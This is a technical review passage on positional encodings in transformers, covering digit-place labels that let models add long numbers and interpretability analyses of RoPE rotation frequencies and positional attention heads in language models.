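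According to *Position Encoding in Transformers*, the stated reason is that Kimi K3's developers could continue training up to a million tokens without rescaling or interpolating RoPE. This helps with training on long text, but it is not evidence of length generalization, because the model reached its million-token window by training at that length.

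## Positions shaped to the symmetry of arithmetic tasks

None of the nine general-purpose encodings that Altabaa and colleagues compared let a model add binary numbers much longer than those in training. Yet column addition applies the same rule at every digit place. In 2024, three groups showed that transformers can use this regularity if their positional information is based on digit place instead of token order.

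### A symmetry that token order hides

Number the places of a sum from the right, starting with the ones. Let a_k and b_k be the digits in place k, and c_k the carry that arrives there. The answer's digit and the next carry are

s_k = (a_k + b_k + c_k) mod 10

c_(k+1) = 1 if a_k + b_k + c_k ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise

The addition rule is the same at every place k, so it has shift symmetry. Appending a zero to both numbers moves every digit up one place and appends a zero to the answer. For example, 653 + 149 = 802 becomes 6,530 + 1,490 = 8,020.

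The order of the tokens obscures this. Suppose we write every number with its ones digit first, so that the model can work out the carries as it goes. The first sum is then "356+941=208". To write the 2, the model must read the 3 and the 9, which are seven and three tokens back from the equals sign. To write the next digit, it must read the 5 and the 4, which are at the same offsets from the 2. With two five-digit numbers, these offsets are 11 and 5, and with n digits they are 2n + 1 and n. A head that always looks seven tokens back from the equals sign would find the first number's ones digit in the three-digit sum, but its ten-thousands digit in the five-digit one.

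A relative kernel can't follow an offset that grows like this. However, *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* excludes addition from its theorem because the targets depend on token content. A model could instead use content to find the plus sign and count digits from there. Nevermann and Gros suspect that a similar step, measuring the distance back to a marker, is the bottleneck in their delayed-copying task.

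### Numbering the digit places

Relabelling the tokens makes this counting unnecessary:

```
tokens         3  5  6  +  9  4  1  =  2  0  8
token order    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11
digit place    1  2  3  0  1  2  3  0  1  2  3
```

The model predicts each answer digit from the token before it, and the two digits it needs both have a position label one higher than that token's. This holds for every digit place and every length.

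In their 2023 work on RASP-L, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues put such labels into the text as matching letters in front of the digits. These index hints double the length of the input, and the model must also write the answer's letters. In May 2024, Cho, Cha and colleagues (*Position Coupling*) and McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*) independently moved the labels into the positional encoding, using a learned vector for each label. During training, the labels start from a random number, so short sums also train the vectors for high labels, much as with randomized positions.

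McLeish and colleagues call their vectors Abacus embeddings and use the labels shown above. Position coupling pads the numbers with zeros and reverses only the answer. It also gives the equals sign the label next to that of the ones digit, so that the first answer digit follows the same rule as the others:

```
tokens    6  5  3  +  0  4  9  =  2  0  7  0
labels    6  7  8  9  6  7  8  9  8  7  6  5
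```

To write the 7, the model is at a token with label 7 and uses the two digits with label 6, which are 6 and 0, plus the carry from the tens place. The tens digits, 5 and 4, add up to 9, but the answer has a 0 in that place, so the total must have been 10 and the carry is 1. The next digit is therefore 6 + 0 + 1 = 7.

In a trained one-layer, two-head model, Cho and colleagues found that one head attended to the two digits to be added, and the other to the three tokens that determine the carry. They also proved that a model with one layer and two heads can add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the number of coordinates in a token's vector. For d = 57, that is more than a million digits.

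In *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (June 2024), Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues instead kept an ordinary relative encoding and padded every number on the left to the same length. If that length is 20, digits with the same place value are always 21 tokens apart, whether the numbers have three digits or fifteen.

### How far the trained models reach

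| Method | Digits in training | Digits in test | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position coupling, one layer | up to 10 | 70 | over 95% |
| Position coupling, one layer | up to 20 | 135 | over 95% |
| Position coupling, one layer | up to 30 | 200 | over 95% |
| Abacus, standard transformer | up to 20 | up to 100 | 92.9% |
| Abacus, reused layers | up to 20 | up to 100 | 99.1% |

The position coupling figures are medians over eight runs at the stated test length, while the Abacus figures are averages over sums longer than any in training. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, models with index hints failed completely from 70 digits onward, and NoPE and ordinary learned positions did even worse.

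Sabbaghi and colleagues trained on numbers of at most five digits and tested on up to 50. Accuracy fluctuated widely and declined gradually but stayed high well beyond five digits, then fell abruptly at 50. They attribute the abrupt drop to the format, because 50-digit numbers leave no room for the padding that separated the two numbers in every training example. An absolute encoding failed at six digits.

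Cho's and Sabbaghi's groups trained their models without long sums, but both used long sums to choose which version of each model to keep.

How far position coupling generalizes also depends on the training length. Training on sums of up to 160 digits was enough for 500-digit sums, but training on up to 80 digits was not. This is probably because nothing forces the learned vectors to respect the shift symmetry. When a model is trained on 30-digit sums, two labels in the same input are never more than about 30 apart, so most of the competing labels in a 200-digit sum are at distances that training didn't cover.

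### The group behind the labels

Relabelling first identifies all the positions that play the same role, such as the three tens digits in a sum. What remains is a line of digit places, and shifts along it form the same group as shifts along a text. If π(i) is the label of token i, a relative encoding of the labels gives the logit

qᵀA(π(i) − π(j))k

where A is a representation of shifts by digit places.

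Position coupling takes a group-theoretic first step by giving equivalent positions the same label. In its main form, it then encodes the labels as learned vectors, which don't form a representation because the vector for label 8 need not have any particular relation to the vector for label 7. Cho and colleagues also tried RoPE on the coupled labels, which does give a representation. After training on up to 40 digits, this model worked up to about 100, whereas RoPE with ordinary positions failed just past 40. With the same training length, the model with learned vectors worked up to 200 digits, the most its table of vectors allowed. The coupled RoPE model had twelve layers and the learned-vector model had one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding, but most of the benefit seems to come from giving equivalent positions the same label.

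The labels reflect a second symmetry of addition, since swapping the two numbers doesn't change their sum. Subtraction lacks this symmetry, yet models that McLeish and colleagues trained on a mixture of additions and subtractions handled longer examples of both. Presumably the causal mask lets the model distinguish the first number from the second.

Other tasks need different position labels. A relative kernel can't reverse an input if the labels follow token order, because the offset between each output token and its source varies. Giving both tokens the same label makes the offset constant. With such labels, a one-layer model from Cho and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 40 tokens was almost perfect on inputs of up to 300.

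Multiplication has a different shift symmetry. Appending a zero to one factor appends a zero to the product but leaves the other factor unchanged. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore give each digit of the multiplier a constant vector and use relative vectors for everything else. They trained the model on three-digit multipliers and other factors of up to five digits. With 16-digit factors, it kept 90% of its original accuracy, while a purely relative encoding failed.

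They also tried to teach a model with an absolute encoding the symmetry of addition through the data, by appending zeros to its training sums. The model learned these shifted sums almost perfectly but still failed on longer numbers. In 10-digit sums, most of its errors were in the ones digit, even though it could add one-digit numbers. In training, the high places had nonzero digits only when the ones digits were zero, and the model had apparently learned this coincidence.

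### What relabelling leaves unsolved

Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, offer a theory of why coupling works. They prove that an idealized form of attention generalizes to longer inputs if each output depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens and these lie within a fixed distance of one another. Coupling removes the distance requirement by giving distant but related tokens nearby labels. The limit on the number of tokens still applies, and addition meets it when the model writes one digit at a time, because five tokens determine each new digit.

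Sabbaghi and colleagues' model writes all the digits at once, so it can't use the previous answer digit to find the carry. When the two digits in a place add up to 9, that place passes on a carry only if it receives one. In 99,999 + 1, the first digit of the answer therefore depends on every place. They found that accuracy fell as carries passed through longer chains of such places, and that training on more sums with long chains helped. Random tests mostly miss the problem because, by a rough count, a carry passes through five such places in a row in only about one in 5,000 random sums of 50-digit numbers.

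Adding many numbers also violates the first requirement, since each digit of the answer depends on a growing number of digits. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) solves this by having the model write out running totals, so that each step adds only two numbers. Every token gets two labels, one for the digit's place and one for the number's place in the list. These labels arrange the tokens on a grid with separate shifts along its two axes. After training on at most 10 numbers of 10 digits, the models had a median accuracy of at least 90% on up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. With the same running totals, NoPE and FIRE failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits. For multiplication, each token gets three labels. Models trained on factors of up to 10 digits reached at least 78.55% when one factor had up to 20 digits and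 the other up to 15.

Training must also cover every case of the rule. *NCPU* (2026) describes a learned, non-transformer adder that applies one local rule across a grid. When the training sums were too short for a carry to pass through an intermediate place, accuracy fell as the test numbers got longer. Once training included such carries, accuracy hardly depended on the length of the test numbers.

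### How much of the algorithm the designer supplies

*Position as Probability* (2025) objects that these methods achieve their accuracy "at the cost of hand-crafted supervision" and collapse when the pattern of the input changes. It proposes that the model learn a probability distribution over positions instead. The objection has merit because, once the digits are aligned, the remaining rule has only 200 cases (two digits with ten possible values each, with or without a carry), and short sums contain all of them. Someone also has to write a program that recognizes the numbers and assigns the labels.

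Every encoding builds in an assumption, but RoPE's shift symmetry and ALiBi's preference for nearby tokens suit a much wider range of data than digit labels do. Digit labels are useful only for numbers, and not even for every task with numbers. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, Abacus scored 68.6% and FIRE 55.3%. When the lists grew to 30 numbers, Abacus scored 9.7% and FIRE 21.4%. The labels, which describe the numbers but not the list, helped with longer numbers and hurt with longer lists. The addition results are therefore good evidence that a transformer can apply an alignment it is given, but not that it can discover one.

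Ordinary language models may not learn a single rule for all digit places. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. A model organized this way would have no circuit ready for a new place.

Predictive Position Coupling, a method from Golowich and colleagues, reduces hand design by having the model predict the position labels itself. They report significant length generalization on tasks where the right labels depend on the input. McLeish and colleagues improved addition by combining Abacus with either RoPE or FIRE, but they did not test natural language. Sabbaghi and colleagues placed up to 20 random text tokens before, between and after the numbers, and reserved some heads for digit-based positions. Addition worked about as well as it did without the text.

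### Positions and composition

Even well-chosen positions may not be enough for a model to combine familiar parts correctly. Sargsyan (2026) tested this in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* by having models draw curves on surfaces. On a torus, the surface of a doughnut, the letters a and b stand for loops in the two directions, and a word such as "aab" specifies which loops to draw in sequence. The models were trained on words of one or two letters and tested on words of up to ten.

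A functorial decoder draws the loop for each letter separately and joins the pieces, so its output for two words written together is always their separate outputs joined, much as a homomorphism maps a product to the product of the images. Sargsyan compared this decoder with an attention model that had 3.4 times as many parameters and a positional encoding derived from the group. Both reached a similar training loss, but on eight-letter words the attention model's error per loop was 2.05, compared with 0.73 for the functorial decoder. Sargsyan concludes that attention mixes information between the pieces, and that a suitable positional encoding doesn't prevent this.

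The paper also claims to prove that softmax attention can't satisfy the joining rule while giving the same output for words that the group treats as equal. This proof is less convincing because it requires the attention model's outputs to be identical but lets the functorial decoder's outputs differ by a continuous deformation. It also assumes that different keys always lead to different outputs, which is false if the value matrix is zero. The experiments are better evidence, although the target curves are loops joined end to end, so the functorial decoder has part of the answer built in.

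Sargsyan uses addition of longer numbers as an opening example but doesn't test it. Addition doesn't split into independent pieces, because carries pass between digits, yet attention with coupled labels extends to 200-digit sums. The architecture also matters for addition. With the same Abacus labels, McLeish and colleagues reduced the error on longer sums from 7.1% to 0.9% by applying the same layers repeatedly and feeding the input back in.

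## Interpreting position-dependent computation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and activations to work out which algorithm it runs. For an attention head, they usually start from the matrix B = W_QᵀW_K, which gives the logit x_iᵀBx_j for two tokens with vectors x_i and x_j. How much they can learn from B about the head's use of position depends on the positional encoding.

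With an additive encoding, B acts on both content and position, and the four-term expansion separates them only in the first layer. In later layers, an analyst has to estimate which part of the residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds its output) is positional. ALiBi is easier to interpret because the positional part of the logit is −mt, where m is a slope chosen by the designer.

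Under RoPE, B is the right matrix only at offset 0. Let Q_m and K_m be the two rows of W_Q and W_K that produce the m-th rotating pair. At offset t the matrix is

```
B(t) = Σ_m [ cos(ω_m t)·C_m + sin(ω_m t)·S_m ]
C_m = Q_mᵀK_m        S_m = −Q_mᵀJK_m
```

where J generates rotations of the plane. A head with 64 pairs therefore has 128 fixed matrices to examine instead of one. Only the sine terms distinguish a key t places back from one t places ahead. For a given query and key, each pair's two terms combine into one cosine, a_m cos(ω_m t + φ_m).

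*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) describes how to use this split to speed up heads that retrieve distant tokens by content. The slow pairs change little with distance, so they alone can select candidate tokens with little compute.

### Reading a preferred offset from the phases

Take a head with two pairs, which turn by 1 and 0.1 radians per token, and suppose every token has the same query and the same key:

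```
           fast pair            slow pair
query      (1, 0)               (1, 0)
key        (−0.654, −0.757)     (0.921, 0.389)
```

The key's fast pair points at 229° and its slow pair at 22.9°, while both of the query's pairs point at 0°. Each position of offset turns the query's fast pair by 57.3° relative to the key's, so the fast pairs line up at offset 229/57.3 = 4 and again every 6.28 positions, near offsets 10 and 17. The slow pair turns 5.73° per position, so it also lines up at offset 4, but not again until about 67. The head therefore attends preferentially to the token four places back.

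| Offset | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.27 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 1.54 | 1.79 | 1.99 |
| Logit without the sine terms | 0.27 | 1.53 | 1.28 | 0.62 | 1.05 | 1.18 |

An analyst who looked only at B would compute 0.27 and miss the peak. Without the sine terms, the nearby peak moves from offset 4 to offset 3.

The calculation is easy because the query and key are the same for every token. In general, the amplitudes and phases change with the content, which makes it hard to isolate a positional factor, as *LLM Biases* (2026) points out. But some heads in language models come close to the easy case. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang et al., 2026) studies heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that concentrate their attention at a fixed offset. In Qwen, the offsets include 0, 1 and 2, as well as some above 500. The pattern persists when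 the prompt consists of random tokens.

Before rotation, the queries of such a head all point in nearly the same direction, and so do its keys. The phases are therefore almost constant across tokens, and the fast and medium pairs produce the peak. Singh and colleagues found the same kind of shared direction in their one-head copying model. Cheng and colleagues trace the shared direction to the token vectors, which lie near a cone whose axis W_Q and W_K pick out. They also prove that gradient descent produces fixed-offset heads in a shallow model, but the proof assumes the cone and a suitable set of frequencies, so it doesn't explain where the cone comes from.

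### Fast pairs for position, slow pairs for content

Barbero and colleagues give the most widely cited account of how models use RoPE, in which the fast pairs build positional heads and the slow pairs carry content. They measured the average length of each of the 128 pairs in the queries and keys of Gemma 7B. The product of a pair's query and key lengths is the most that the pair can contribute to the logit. The slow pairs were by far the longest on average in every layer. The fast pairs mattered mainly in a few heads, especially in the first and last layers. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out, one attending to the current token and the other to the previous one.

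A head without a positional encoding can't do either job by itself. If the same token occurs twice in a row, both copies have the same key in the first layer, so neither can receive more than half of the attention.

Another head in Gemma combines fast and slow pairs. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token at the start of the text. The fast pairs detect when an apostrophe is in the previous position, and a slow pair, which rotates by 0.0002 radians per token, makes the start token the default. In this slow pair, an ordinary query is about (−4.1, 11.3), an ordinary key is (11.2, −3.5), and the start token's key is (−2.5, 1.3). The query's dot product is −85.5 with an ordinary key and 24.9 with the start token's key.

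Across Gemma's window of 8,000 tokens, this pair turns by about 94°. The phases let the signal survive that rotation, and at the far end of the window the two products are about −106 and 21. The signal fails beyond the window. By the same arithmetic, the start token's contribution turns negative at a distance of about 11,000 tokens, which fits the expectation of Barbero and colleagues that the mechanism breaks down in long enough texts.

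They tested the account by training 2-billion-parameter models in which only some of the pairs rotate. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions with answers.

| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

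Stopping the slowest quarter of the rotations did no harm, as the account predicts. But stopping the fastest quarter also did very little harm, and perplexity on Wikipedia fell slightly. The remaining pairs turn by up to 0.1 radians per token, which may be fast enough for most positional heads. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model can do without the slowest rotations than that it needs the fastest ones.

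### Measuring positional and symbolic behavior

The length of a pair limits its effect but doesn't show what the pair does. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, define positional and symbolic behavior by holding the query fixed and rearranging the earlier keys among their positions. A head is positional on that input if each position keeps its logit whichever key is there, and symbolic if each key keeps its logit wherever it goes.

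A head that is both positional and symbolic must give every earlier key the same logit. Replacing key a with key b at position 1 leaves the logit unchanged because the head is positional, and moving key b to position 2 leaves it unchanged because the head is symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which the variance of the logits is at most the sum of two averages. One measures how far the head departs from positional behavior, and the other measures how far it departs from symbolic behavior.

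A real head is scored by swapping two blocks of the input and comparing its attention to those two positions before and after the swap. If the attention stays at (0.8, 0.2), the positional score for that swap is 1. The symbolic score is 0.47, the cosine similarity with (0.2, 0.8), which is what the attention would be if the weights had moved with the blocks. Because attention weights are never negative, the lower score is rarely close to zero. Uniform attention scores 1 on both measures.

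Urrutia and colleagues computed positional and symbolic scores for attention heads in Gemma-2-2b, two Llama-3.2 models and two Qwen2 models. The prompt listed 256 people with their favorite colors and then asked for one person's color. In Gemma, early heads were mostly positional and late heads mostly symbolic. They then scored each rotating pair of dimensions as if it were a separate head. Slow pairs were symbolic, moderately fast ones were positional, and the fastest scored high on both, which means their attention was nearly uniform.

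Some of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. A pair that hardly turns within the prompt can't distinguish positions, so it has to look symbolic. The fastest pair makes a full turn every 6.3 tokens, and each block was one short sentence, so averaging the attention over a block removes much of that pair's effect. This may explain the uniform result. A head's scores also changed with the question. As the requested person moved from the start of the list toward the end, heads that had looked symbolic gradually became more positional. The labels therefore apply to a head only on a particular input.

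Urrutia and colleagues also restricted the frequencies that a head can use, but only in models with one layer, one head and, in most cases, one rotating pair. They trained a separate model for each of ten speeds, from no rotation up to one full turn over the 33-token input. In one task, the last token specifies a position and the model must output the symbol there. Models with slow rotations failed at this. Models with faster rotations failed at a second task, in which the model must find the entry that contains a given symbol. In a third task, the model must find the last of several entries with the same symbol. A single speed wasn't enough, but a model with one unrotated pair and one slowly rotating pair solved it.

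Accuracy also depended on the answer's position in the input. When the rotation was too slow for the position task, accuracy was lowest in the middle, where a target has close competitors on both sides, not just one as at the end. When the rotation was too fast for the symbol task, accuracy was highest in the middle.

These experiments show cause and effect in very small models, but nobody restricted the frequencies of the language models. They also show that "fast" is relative to the length of the input. One turn in 33 tokens is 0.19 radians per token, while one turn in 4,000 tokens is 0.0016 radians per token, which is in the slower half of RoPE's usual frequencies.

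### When coordinates have a meaning

Many different weight matrices give exactly the same logits. Without rotations, we can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix G and W_K by the inverse transpose of G, and B stays the same. The individual coordinates of a query then have no meaning, so an analyst should study only quantities that this change preserves, such as B and its eigenvalues. Li (2026) follows this rule in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, which compares heads from seven language models.

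RoPE removes most of this freedom. G must preserve B(t) at every offset, so its transpose has to commute with all the rotations. If the frequencies are all different, G can only rotate and rescale the two coordinates within each pair. RoPE therefore gives the analyst a fixed set of planes to examine, each with a known frequency. Under RoPE, B alone also does not determine the head's kernel. In a control experiment, Li shuffled the rotating coordinates of W_Q and W_K together, which left B unchanged but changed the kernel by assigning directions to different frequencies.

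Learned dense rotations, as in LieRE or the algebraic encodings of Kogkalidis and colleagues, hide these planes again. Two training runs can produce generators whose entries look unrelated even though the models compute the same logits. On a sequence, a change of basis turns such an encoding into RoPE with learned frequencies. The analyst applies it to W_Q and W_K and then reads the speeds and phases as usual.

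The remedy doesn't give a unique answer if two planes rotate at the same speed, because we can divide their four coordinates into two planes in infinitely many ways. Only the sum of the two planes' contributions is then meaningful. If the speeds are close but not equal, the planes are unique but unstable, so a little more training can change them completely while barely changing the logits. Encodings such as PaTH, whose matrices depend on the tokens and don't commute, have no common set of planes.

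### Position and symmetry that the weights don't show

Even a complete account of the rotations can miss part of how a model uses position. Under Urrutia and colleagues' definition, a head without a positional encoding is symbolic on every input, because its logits don't involve the position numbers. But its keys may contain positions that earlier layers recovered from the causal mask, and the head can match those positions as if they were content. Attention to the first token raises a similar problem. The apostrophe head in Gemma attends to the start token when the pattern it detects is absent, and this default depends on a special key that isn't part of the encoding.

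Symmetry is also hard to read from weights. In *Observable- and Positional-Encoding-Dependent Symmetry Readout from Neural Network Weights*, Chiba, Sugiyama and Uranishi (2026) trained small networks to represent shapes in the plane and studied whether the trained weights reveal a shape's symmetries, such as the three-fold symmetry of an equilateral triangle. A positional encoding φ turns the coordinates of a point into sines and cosines, from which the network computes the point's signed distance from the edge of the shape.

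The test requires a matrix ρ(g) such that φ(gx) = ρ(g)φ(x), so that rotating a point x by g and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding x and then multiplying by ρ(g). Rotating the shape is then equivalent to replacing the first weight matrix W with Wρ(g)⁻¹. The analyst makes this replacement and checks whether WᵀW stays the same.

When the encoding takes sines and cosines of each coordinate separately, the matrix ρ(g) exists for a quarter turn, which swaps the two coordinates and changes a sign, but not for a 120° turn. A 120° turn mixes the coordinates inside each sine, and expanding the result gives products of sines and cosines, which no matrix can produce from the separate values. A network can still learn the triangle well with this encoding, but this test can't detect the exact symmetry in its weights. Chiba and colleagues prove that, for suitable measures and a fully trained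 network, the test detects an exact symmetry only if both the shape and the encoding have it. If three axes 120° apart replace the two coordinate axes, the test can detect the triangle's symmetry but no longer the quarter turn.

The experiments used shapes, not text, and the analyst has to propose each symmetry in advance. Still, when any readout of this kind doesn't find a symmetry in the weights, the symmetry may be absent, the encoding may have no matrix for it, or the network may represent it in a way that the chosen measure misses.

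### Circles that models learn for themselves

Models also develop circular or helical features that no encoding supplies. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. Tokens vary in length, so the token positions from RoPE or ALiBi don't give this count.

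"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" averaged a language model's internal vectors at each count of characters in the current line, from 1 to 150. These averages form a helix-like curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Replacing a vector's component in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line, so the model uses the curve to decide where to break lines.

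A "boundary head" then compares the count with the line width. Its query and key matrices shift one curve along the other, so that the logit is highest when the width exceeds the count by a certain amount. Suppose the counts lay exactly on an orbit, with v_i = U^i v_0 for an orthogonal matrix U. A head with the matrix U^(−r) would give count i and width k the logit

v_iᵀU^(−r)v_k = v_0ᵀU^(k−i−r)v_0

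which depends only on k − i and peaks when r characters remain. This is the algebra of the sinusoidal encoding, with characters in place of tokens. One such head can't tell 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several with different values of r.

The fit to a group is only approximate. In an exact orbit, features would cover equally wide ranges at every count, but the model's features cover wider ranges at higher counts. Gurnee and colleagues found that circular (Fourier) components explain up to 10% less of the variance than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions.

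The character curve lies in the residual stream, and attention heads build it by adding up token lengths, whereas RoPE rotates queries and keys by a fixed step per token. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work that found helices in GPT-2's learned position vectors and in the number representations that models use for arithmetic. A circle in a model's activations is therefore not evidence that a rotary encoding produced it.

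### Finding circuits and describing them

So far the algebra has helped researchers describe circuits more than find them. The main exception is heads that attend at a fixed offset in RoPE models. Barbero and colleagues could consistently identify these heads in Gemma by their use of the fastest-rotating pairs. In three RoPE models, Li used only the weights to measure how much of each head's rotary interaction lies in the sine terms. This share correlated at 0.42 to 0.53 with how strongly the head attends to the previous token. It can help researchers list candidate heads, but an attention map shows the same heads directly.

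Li also measured how close the eigenvalues of B are to being purely imaginary, like those of the rotation generator J. In the RoPE models, the five strongest previous-token heads had a median rank on this measure between the 79th and 89th percentile of all heads in their model. In three models with learned absolute positions and one with ALiBi, the median was between the 14th and 26th. The two groups separate perfectly, but with seven models this would happen by chance 1 time in 35. The same weight measure has to be interpreted differently for each encoding, and an analyst who read it the same way in GPT-2 as in Llama would pick out the wrong heads.

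Li removed the sine terms from one head at a time and measured the loss on repeated random sequences, a task that relies on induction heads. In each RoPE model, the loss rose most when Li altered one of the two heads with the highest previous-token scores. It rose from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. This is strong evidence that those heads depend on the phases. But the previous-token scores came from running the models, and removing the sine terms from other high-scoring heads had almost no effect.

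Inspecting the weights was no better for finding a circuit before it formed. Across 22 Pythia training checkpoints, the rotational signature appeared at the same time as the previous-token behavior, and Li couldn't reliably identify the future head beforehand. The signature also isn't necessary for the circuit. In small two-layer models, a penalty that removed the sine terms delayed the circuit by a factor of about 1.4, but the models still learned the task, and their kernels still peaked at the previous token. A kernel made only of cosines scores the previous and next tokens equally, but this doesn't matter because the causal mask hides the next one.

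In the line-breaking study, Gurnee and colleagues first trained probes, simple models that predict a quantity from the activations, but this failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They made progress only after an automated method had split the activations into millions of sparse features, some of which responded to particular ranges of character counts. They then recognized the curve, which let them describe a large set of interacting features as one simple operation. It also helped them correctly predict, after finding one boundary head, that there had to be others, because a single head's output couldn't curve enough to represent the remaining characters precisely.
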